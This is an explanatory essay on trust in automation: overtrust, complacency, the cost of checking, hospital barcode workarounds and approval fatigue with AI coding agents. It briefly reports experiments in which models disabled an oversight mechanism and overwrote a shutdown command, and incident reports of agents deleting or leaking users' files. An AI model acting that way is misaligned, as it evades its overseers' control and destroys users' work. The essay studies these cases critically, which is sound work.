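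Goals are also useful for predicting AI agents because agents find their own means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which criticises loose intentional language, gives the example of a coding agent that decides to download a software library nobody mentioned. Someone who knows the agent's goal can expect it to look for another library if the first is unavailable, which a list of its past actions wouldn't predict. Avoiding intentional language could even be dangerous if it led people to overlook that a system with a badly specified goal may pursue it by harmful means, which Summerfield and colleagues accept could happen.

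They nonetheless argue that intentional language has misled experts before. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing separately for the water and the bird. The researchers had raised the animals, wanted them to succeed and relied on striking anecdotes. When Herb Terrace systematically analysed videos of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

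Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it, "Nothing else matters." The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers called this scheming, but the model may just have been following an emphatic instruction. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out that AI systems scheme, but they want studies to include control conditions, rest on clearer theories and use mental terms only when the evidence supports them.

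The critics' best argument is that people can explain anything a model does afterwards by giving it a motive. Someone who thinks a model wants to survive can say that it resists shutdown for that reason, or that it complies to hide what it wants. This feels like an explanation, but it predicts nothing because it fits every outcome. Ordinary verbs add to the problem, because writing that a model "understands" a question assumes that models can understand, which is the point in dispute.

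The intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by what it believes and wants, is useful only when it makes predictions that could fail. Summerfield and colleagues mention models that were told to shut down while solving a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. One explanation is that they want to keep running, and another is that training has made them want to finish the task. An experimenter could test these explanations by sending the command after the last problem. A model that wants to keep running should still resist, while one that wants to finish the task should comply, so the result could show that one of the explanations is wrong.

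Most users can't run such tests, but they can ask what they would expect an AI to do in an unfamiliar situation if it had the goal they attribute to it. For example, a driver who thinks a car "wants" to stay in its lane will usually predict it well, but one who thinks it "wants" to keep its passengers safe will also expect it to brake for hazards that nobody designed it to detect.

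## Overtrust, complacency and the cost of checking

A driver who believes that a car will brake for every hazard has little reason to watch the road. This is overtrust, and it can come from underestimating either the chance that the system will fail or the harm if it does. Someone who knows that a chatbot gets one medicine dose in fifty wrong still overtrusts it if they haven't thought about what a wrong dose would do.

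These errors matter because nobody can check everything. Looking up the source of an answer takes time, and a driver who watches the road can't read, so people need some way to decide which checks are worth making.

### When checking pays

A check is worth making when

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI tool fills in customs forms and makes a costly mistake in 2 per cent of them. Checking a form takes $20 worth of a person's time.

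| Loss if the form is wrong | Average loss per unchecked form | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 | $20 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $20 | $20 | Makes no difference |
| $500 | $10 | $20 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they help to separate overtrust from reasonable reliance that turned out badly. A user who never checks the $500 forms will lose $500 on about one form in fifty, or about $1,000 over 100 forms. Checking them all would cost $2,000, so relying on the tool is sensible even though it sometimes leads to a loss. The replacement test leads to the same conclusion, since an informed and attentive person would also have skipped the check and suffered the same loss.

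If a tool makes errors in 2 per cent of forms and an error on a particular form would cost $5,000, a user who doesn't check that form has made a mistake, even if the form turns out to be right. The user may think that the tool gets only 0.2 per cent of forms wrong, or that an error would cost only $500. Either belief makes the average loss look like $10 rather than $100. Both lead the user to skip the check, but a user with the first belief needs to be told the error rate, while a user with the second needs to be told how much an error would cost.

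The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a fraction *d* of them, the left-hand side becomes chance × *d* × loss. A check that finds one error in ten saves only $10 on average on a $5,000 form, so it isn't worth $20.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not catch an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged how 77 people worked with it on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Some participants hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, then accepted it anyway. People whose final work contained more of the planted errors tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot. People who caught more errors read the task first and edited what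 they pasted. These are correlations, so a rule against copying wouldn't necessarily make anyone more careful.

The loss in the rule should include harm to other people. A clerk who saves ten minutes by not checking a form may be acting in their own interest while a customer risks losing $5,000. The clerk may have judged the tool accurately, in which case better information about it wouldn't change what they do.

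### Following a robot away from the exit

The best-known experiment on overtrust is reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. The researchers then released artificial smoke, and a fire alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot through the smoke.

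Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher. When it performed badly, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one. Participants then filled in a survey behind a closed door. When they came out into the smoke, the robot was lit up in red, with its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs.

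The team also tried more blatant failures:

- **Breakdown:** The robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. People still followed it in the emergency.
- **Bad directions:** During the emergency, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way and no visible exit. Some people went where it pointed, and the majority did not leave by the way they had come in.

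Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Of the project's 42 volunteers, 16 were split among all the follow-up conditions, too few to show which failure put people off most.

The participants may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. They had volunteered for a university study, and could assume that the researchers would not let them come to harm and had some reason for putting a robot in the corridor. Participants' later comments partly support this. According to members of the team, most thought either that the robot knew more than they did or that nobody could or would have programmed it to lead people astray. Anyone who suspected that the smoke was fake also had little to lose by following the robot.

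The objection makes the experiment poor evidence of how many people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire, but it does less to show that the problem would disappear outside the laboratory. People in a real building would probably also assume that the owner who installed a rescue robot had tested it. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

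Time pressure also affects the checking rule, because stopping to look for another exit in a fire can take more time than it saves. Here, though, checking would have taken almost no time, because participants had walked in through a marked doorway shortly before. People in fires often head for the entrance they know even when another exit is closer, so the robot probably changed where they went. A person or an illuminated arrow pointing the same way would have made a useful comparison.

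Another experiment is harder to explain by trust in experimenters. In 2017, Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked door of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 per cent of the time, and people on their own about 80 per cent of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen people thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. With dozens of people asleep upstairs, even a very small chance of a bomb would justify keeping the door shut, though some may have thought a bomb extremely unlikely and wanted to be polite.

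### What people learn about a bad adviser

To apply the checking rule, people need to estimate how often the system is wrong, which they could do by watching its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

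The researchers told the adviser, a language model, which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an adviser that argues skilfully for wrong answers, not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the adviser. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, so every adviser argued for a wrong answer, including those that had been right until then. Some students had a conversation, while others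 saw only a one-line hint.

| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Persuaded in the last round, with feedback | Persuaded in the last round, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the accurate record far more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, students hadn't learned that the second adviser had a bad record, and it still talked 48 per cent of them out of a correct answer. The difference between 48 and 38 per cent could easily be chance, so a bad record didn't make an adviser more persuasive.

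The 67 per cent gave up a correct answer, but most of them probably weren't overtrusting. Each had just seen the adviser get four questions out of four right. They had also learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. A simple formula for estimating a success rate from a short record, Laplace's rule, adds one success and one failure to it:

(4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 83%

If a student's own confident answers are right half the time, the adviser has an 83 per cent chance of being right when the two disagree. Switching was therefore the better choice, even though it led to the wrong answer in this case. For the adviser that had been wrong four times, the same estimate is 17 per cent, so the 21 per cent of students who still switched were much less justified.

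The students without feedback are harder to judge. They had no record of the chatbot's accuracy, and chatbots usually do well on questions like these, so some initial trust was reasonable. They could not have known that somebody had instructed this one to mislead them.

Feedback protected people less when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one they had little confidence in answering. Advisers that had always been right persuaded 95 per cent, those that had been right half the time persuaded 80 per cent, and those that had always been wrong persuaded 61 per cent. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, so the 61 per cent is less extreme than it looks. Still, many of these students relied on the adviser even though they had seen it fail four times and had little trust in it, rating its reliability at only 2.5 out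 of 7. In the second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, the three figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

Participants also trusted the adviser from the start. In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online talked either to a language model or to another participant whom the researchers had assigned an answer to defend. In first-round disagreements, before either kind of adviser had a record, the model persuaded 83 per cent and the human advisers 50 per cent. A good record later raised the model's success a little at most, while a mixed record lowered it. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see failures. The gap between the model and the human advisers partly reflects skill, because the humans often knew little about the question and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the model's.

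More surprisingly, noticing an error didn't make people wary of the adviser. In the early conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81 per cent of the true answers that contradicted their own and only 48 per cent of the false ones, so they evidently sensed that something was wrong with many of the false arguments. Yet in the last round, they followed the adviser with the bad record as readily as the other adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

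Enjoying effortful thinking helped people resist the advisers, but knowing the subject didn't. Advisers that flattered the participant in their opening message also succeeded more often, but the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have been the cause.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so a mistake lost them close to nothing and, under the checking rule, little effort would have been justified. They might be more careful with their own money or health. They also could not check the answers, because the researchers excluded anyone who admitted using outside sources. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't learn a chatbot's reliability from conversation alone, but weaker evidence about what people would do if they could easily use a search engine.

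### Warnings and explanations

Many questions people ask chatbots never get a definite answer later, so designers can't count on feedback. The easiest substitute is a warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw feedback under ChatGPT's name in favour of the other. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

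The warning made no visible difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with it and 15.3 per cent without it. But the confidence interval is wide enough to fit either a halving or a doubling of the odds of a change. The students also already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. It might have more effect on people who accept nearly all of an AI's advice. Because Kıyak and colleagues made the cases deliberately ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the students who changed their minds were right to.

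Other research also gives little reason to rely on such warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of studies on false chatbot answers, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising, though few studies have tested them.

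The checking rule suggests why. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which to check, and it doesn't make checking easier. A description of typical failures helps users recognise when errors are more likely. A link to a source lowers the cost of checking. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong and a link cuts the cost of a check from $20 to $2, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $100, instead of $1,000. Training models to express uncertainty could also help people decide when to check, if the models express it where they are more likely to be wrong.

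Explanations are a less obvious case, because a good explanation could help somebody spot a mistake but a fluent one could hide it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very difficult entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement. The five groups of 25 people each saw something different next to the answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving its answer.

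| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people judge whether it is right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw a reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted many more of the right ones, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the group that saw both sides.

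People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which makes it the best choice where a wrong answer would do serious harm. That advantage is uncertain, because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and chance alone could produce a difference of ten points.

Participants in the study judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly when they called the trace helpful, whereas they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly when they called it unhelpful. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could end up with the ones that make people least critical.

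Studies suggest that medical students and doctors perform worse when AI gives them wrong explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations were not significantly better than none. Training doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors completed a 20-hour course on AI before working through six invented cases. About 70 per cent chose to consult ChatGPT, and the doctors whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse.

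### Complacency and the fatal Tesla trip

A chatbot user can choose which answers to check, but a driver supervising an automated car has to keep checking for the whole trip, even if nothing seems to go wrong. Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked, and it has contributed to deaths.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car's driver was using Autopilot, which could steer and keep a distance from the car in front but required him to keep watching the road. Neither he nor Autopilot braked for the lorry, and he died in the crash. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car repeatedly warned him to hold the wheel, and each time he touched it briefly, which stopped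 the warning.

The Tesla driver may have been watching the road even with his hands off the wheel, and the NTSB criticised wheel contact as a poor measure of attention. But he took no action to avoid the lorry, although the investigators thought that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash. They concluded that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. They also blamed Autopilot's design for letting him disengage for so long.

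The crash probably passes the replacement test, since an attentive driver would have seen a lorry crossing the road ahead. But that depends on how attentive a rested person can stay for 37 minutes with almost nothing to do, and staying attentive that long is a lot to expect. Of the several necessary causes of the harm, the driver's inattention was the one that the car's design made more likely.

People who use a reliable system for a long time learn less about how often it fails than they think. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of trips, the chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 perfect trips a driver still can't rule out a failure rate of one trip in a hundred. That rate would be excellent for a system that recommends films but terrible for one that steers at motorway speed, even though the 300 trips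 will have felt like proof that the system was safe.

This is also why feedback worked for the students in Jones and colleagues' study but may not protect drivers. The students' bad advisers were wrong every time, so four rounds were enough to expose them. When failures are rare, nearly all the feedback drivers get is reassuring, and the first failure they see may cause a crash.

A driver can also be right about the chance of failure and still overtrust the car. Suppose inattentive drivers would die once in every 1,000 hours of automated driving. The chance of dying in any given minute is then one in 60,000, which most people would call negligible. If we value a life at $10 million, the average loss is still about $167 a minute, which is more than almost anyone would pay to look at a phone.

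Improving the automation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an older system needs the driver to step in on one trip in 100, and the driver misses 10 per cent of those moments, so one trip in 1,000 ends badly. A better system needs help on only one trip in 500, but its driver has stopped paying attention and misses 60 per cent, so 1.2 trips in 1,000 end badly. A system that fails five times less often is safer only if its user is less than five times as likely to miss a failure. These numbers are invented, and an improvement that large would often be worth having, but a company that tests only the software wouldn't find out how many more failures drivers miss.

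One remedy is to alert people when a failure is most likely. A car could warn the driver that it is approaching a kind of junction it handles badly, so that the driver has a specific reason to look up. This works only for weaknesses that the designers know about, and Autopilot gave no sign that the lorry was a problem. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road works even when the designers don't know the car's weaknesses, but it may miss a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

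### Good advice that people don't use

People can also trust machines too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the human alternative. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency in other settings and called it algorithm appreciation. A person may therefore overtrust one system and underuse another, or do both with the same system at different times.

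Aversion to a program's advice also causes harm. If a program is wrong 2 per cent of the time and the person who overrules it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, overruling it raises the chance of error by eight percentage points. These errors are easy to overlook because people don't file incident reports when a user ignores correct advice.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much good medical advice can go unused. In this trial, 1,298 people in Britain read scenarios about somebody with symptoms, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or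 their own knowledge.

The chatbots knew far more than their users ended up writing down:

| Situation | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot received the full scenario directly | 94.9% |
| Chatbot talked to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the chatbot |
| Participant's final answer after talking to the chatbot | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. The groups were about equal at choosing what to do. Chatbot users chose correctly in at most 44.2 per cent of cases, compared with 56.3 per cent for the chatbots alone.

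The first drop in the table came largely from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A doctor would have asked for the rest. The second drop looks more like underuse. In at least three conversations in ten, the chatbot named a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one.

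Those participants may have had trouble recognising correct suggestions, rather than being stubborn. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39 per cent were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. One participant relied on the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". The chatbots also made serious mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

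The participants weren't ill, and the chatbots dated from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. But gaps in the chatbots' knowledge weren't the main obstacle in this trial, so higher scores on medical exams wouldn't by themselves show that users do better.

Doctors have similar difficulties. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both cases worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. This result is weaker evidence of underuse,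 because neither diagnosis was clearly correct.

Jones and colleagues gave one group of students four correct one-line hints in a row, and the students learned after each question that the hint had been right. When a hint contradicted their own answer, they followed it 32 per cent of the time in the first round and 28 per cent in the fourth. When an adviser argued for the same kind of correct answers in conversation, students followed it 74 per cent of the time in the first round and 90 per cent in the fourth. The hints and the adviser were both always right, so the students were responding largely to how well the adviser argued.

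A general call for more scepticism is therefore risky. It might have helped some of the students who dropped a correct answer because a fluent adviser persuaded them to, but it would have made the others even less likely to take a correct hint. In the medical trial, participants who were more doubtful of everything the chatbot said would have rejected right suggestions as well as wrong ones. They needed help choosing between two or three possible conditions, such as a question about the one symptom that would distinguish them.

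## Workarounds and approval without review

People can skip a check because they trust a system too much, but also because the check stops them from doing their job. A workaround is a user's departure from the intended procedure to get work done despite an obstacle. Suppose a nurse has to scan a patient's wristband before giving a drug, but the patient is asleep with the wristband under the blanket. Scanning a spare copy of the barcode at the desk instead would be a workaround. Scanning another patient's copy would be an error if the nurse picked it up by accident, and sabotage if the nurse did it to hurt the patient.

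People who use workarounds know the procedure and usually want the same result as its designers. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) is about the tension nurses face when they use workarounds to be a "good nurse".

### The hospital barcode study

The classic evidence comes from hospitals that introduced barcode scanners to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the system warns of any mismatch with the prescription. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines two such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers used five methods because each would have revealed only some of the workarounds: they watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the scanners, helped one hospital analyse what could go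 wrong, and studied a month of computer records from four hospitals.

They found 15 types, in three groups:

| What staff did | Types | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a step | 7 | Gave a drug without scanning the wristband | Wrong patient |
| Did a step too early or too late | 1 | Recorded a drug as given before the patient took it | A missed dose that the record shows as taken |
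| Did a step in an unauthorised way | 7 | Scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet | Wrong drug or dose |

Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards or belt rings, or wore several at once like bangles. Others left the computer cart in the corridor because it didn't fit in the room, so from the room they couldn't see its warning that they had the wrong patient.

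Koppel and colleagues identified 31 probable causes of workarounds. Batteries died, patients chewed their wristbands, and the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40 mg tablet. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some of the barcodes and made them unreadable. A few causes, such as missing training or not knowing the hospital's policy, don't fit the definition of a workaround used here, because those nurses didn't know the procedure they were departing from. Training could help them, but it does little when equipment fails.

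When a scan failed or produced a warning, nurses could override it and give a reason. They did so for 10.3 per cent of about 308,000 drug administrations and 4.2 per cent of about 142,000 patient identifications. In roughly three-quarters of the drug overrides, the only reason they gave was that the barcode wouldn't scan.

These percentages don't measure how common workarounds were, because the system may allow a nurse to override a torn barcode, and scanning a copied barcode taped to the door is recorded as a normal scan. The study didn't count injuries either, so it shows which errors the workarounds make possible but not how many patients they harmed.

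Direct observation gives a better idea of how often workarounds happen. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 drug administrations. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, which suggests that workarounds were due more to workload than to ignorance. An earlier analysis of the same data, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues' *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), found that workarounds were associated with medication errors, though busy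 shifts may have contributed to both.

The replacement test gives different results for different workarounds. Harm from scanning a copy of a patient's wristband on the door passes the test if the patient was wearing a readable one, because an informed and attentive nurse could have walked to the bedside and scanned it. If the patient had no readable wristband, the same nurse would have had to choose between delaying the drug and giving it unchecked, so the missing wristband is a large part of the cause.

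Koppel and colleagues doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help much. They argue that following a procedure should nearly always be easier than working around it. Hospitals have found that hard to achieve. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that scanners that fit poorly with clinical work can still easily undo the gain in accuracy.

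### How false alarms hide true ones

Some workarounds disable a warning. Staff at the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied sometimes muted the scanners to avoid disturbing patients, and then couldn't hear warnings about a wrong drug. The scanners also beeped for most functions, so nurses could mistake the beep that signalled a bad scan for an ordinary one, or ignore both.

Even an alarm that nobody could mistake for anything else loses its value if it is usually false. Take an alarm that catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds in 5 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. If a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, then 100,000 checks would give these results:

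| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is true is therefore

99 / 5,094 ≈ 1.9%

The alarm is right about 2 per cent of the time, although it misses almost no real faults. Somebody who hears two alarms a day and investigates every one would find a real fault about once a month. Real and false alarms sound the same, so somebody who understandably learns to ignore them will miss the real faults too.

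A more sensitive alarm would barely help. Even if it caught all 100 faults, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be true, because the 4,995 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alarms true, but an alarm that sounds less readily usually misses more faults.

The barcode records suggest that interruptions were rarely useful. In one year, 23,828 warnings at the four hospitals apparently led nurses to switch to a different drug or patient, or about 2,000 a month. In the one month of override records, which came from an earlier year, nurses made about 37,800 overrides, or roughly 19 for each warning that may have prevented a mistake. Many overrides recorded a failed scan rather than a false alarm, but either could teach nurses that an interruption usually means trouble with the equipment.

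### Permission requests from AI agents

Many AI agents interrupt their users to ask for permission before running a command, changing a file or sending a message. Most of these requests are harmless. As they pile up, people may review them less carefully, which is called approval fatigue.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Most also said some requests made them more careful, especially requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges (76.6 per cent).

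Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action this way. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

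Seventy per cent of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and get more approval requests. Developers who inspected changes line by line were more careful with four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

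Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may not notice how little they read. The surveys also can't show whether careless approval does damage. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had deleted, overwritten or leaked files or had flaws that could let this happen. The user's review played a part in 105 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. Some reports involved both.

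Many reports had causes other than the user's actions. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168, and weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218. Like other incident collections, this one doesn't count the uses that went without incident, so the 80 cases are little help in estimating how risky automatic approval is.

The two kinds of case should be judged differently. With automatic approval, the user has no request to read when the damage happens, so the response that matters is their earlier decision to turn requests off. One Cursor user turned off the tool's deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. This workaround is much like muting a scanner, because the user removed a safeguard that was in the way and it was still off when they needed it.

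Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an uninformative permission request. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The agent asked for permission to run a script several lines long, with its own error handling and checks. A person who can't read such a script can only guess whether to approve it, and if it had done harm, most of the blame would belong to the design of the request.

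### When approving without reading makes sense

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are tired or careless. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If more than 93 per cent of its requests are harmless, users who read every word should approve at least 93 per cent.

Approving without reading can also be the better choice. Suppose one request in 1,000 would cause a $200 loss, and reading a request takes 15 seconds, which is worth 25 cents of the user's time. The average loss from an unread request is 20 cents, which is less than the 25 cents spent reading it, so reading isn't worthwhile even if the user would catch every harmful request.

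The result changes when the loss is large. If the harmful request would destroy the only copy of a database worth $20,000, the average loss from an unread request is $20, and a user who catches half of the harmful ones saves an average of $10 per request at a cost of 25 cents. Routine approval is therefore sensible when an agent works on copies of files in a closed-off folder, but reckless when the same agent has access to a company's live records. Several of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed seemed to follow this logic and paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment.

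Requests that need close review can appear in the same window, with the same button, as requests that don't. People distinguish between them to some extent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 36 per cent of developers often approved access to the internet or connected tools without close review, while 21 per cent did so for passwords and other sensitive files. But 21 per cent is still a lot for sensitive files, so a habit that makes sense for most requests seems to spread to some where it doesn't.

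### Fewer requests and standing rules

The most obvious remedy is for the agent to ask for approval only when something is at stake. Another is to let people decide in advance, with rules such as "never delete anything". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested both on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

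The first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask about | User's own rules |
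|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for excessive actions that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Fewer requests saved some effort but didn't make people visibly more careful about those that remained. Fatigue has little time to build up over 18 actions, so the test may have missed a benefit that could appear after weeks of use. The design also depends on the model referring every risky action to a person, which it did here but may not always do.

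The rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because people put off deciding. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulation, participants had also said how the agent should handle several example actions. In 24 of the 56 cases where someone answered "never" but then set the rule to "ask", they approved the action when it came up.

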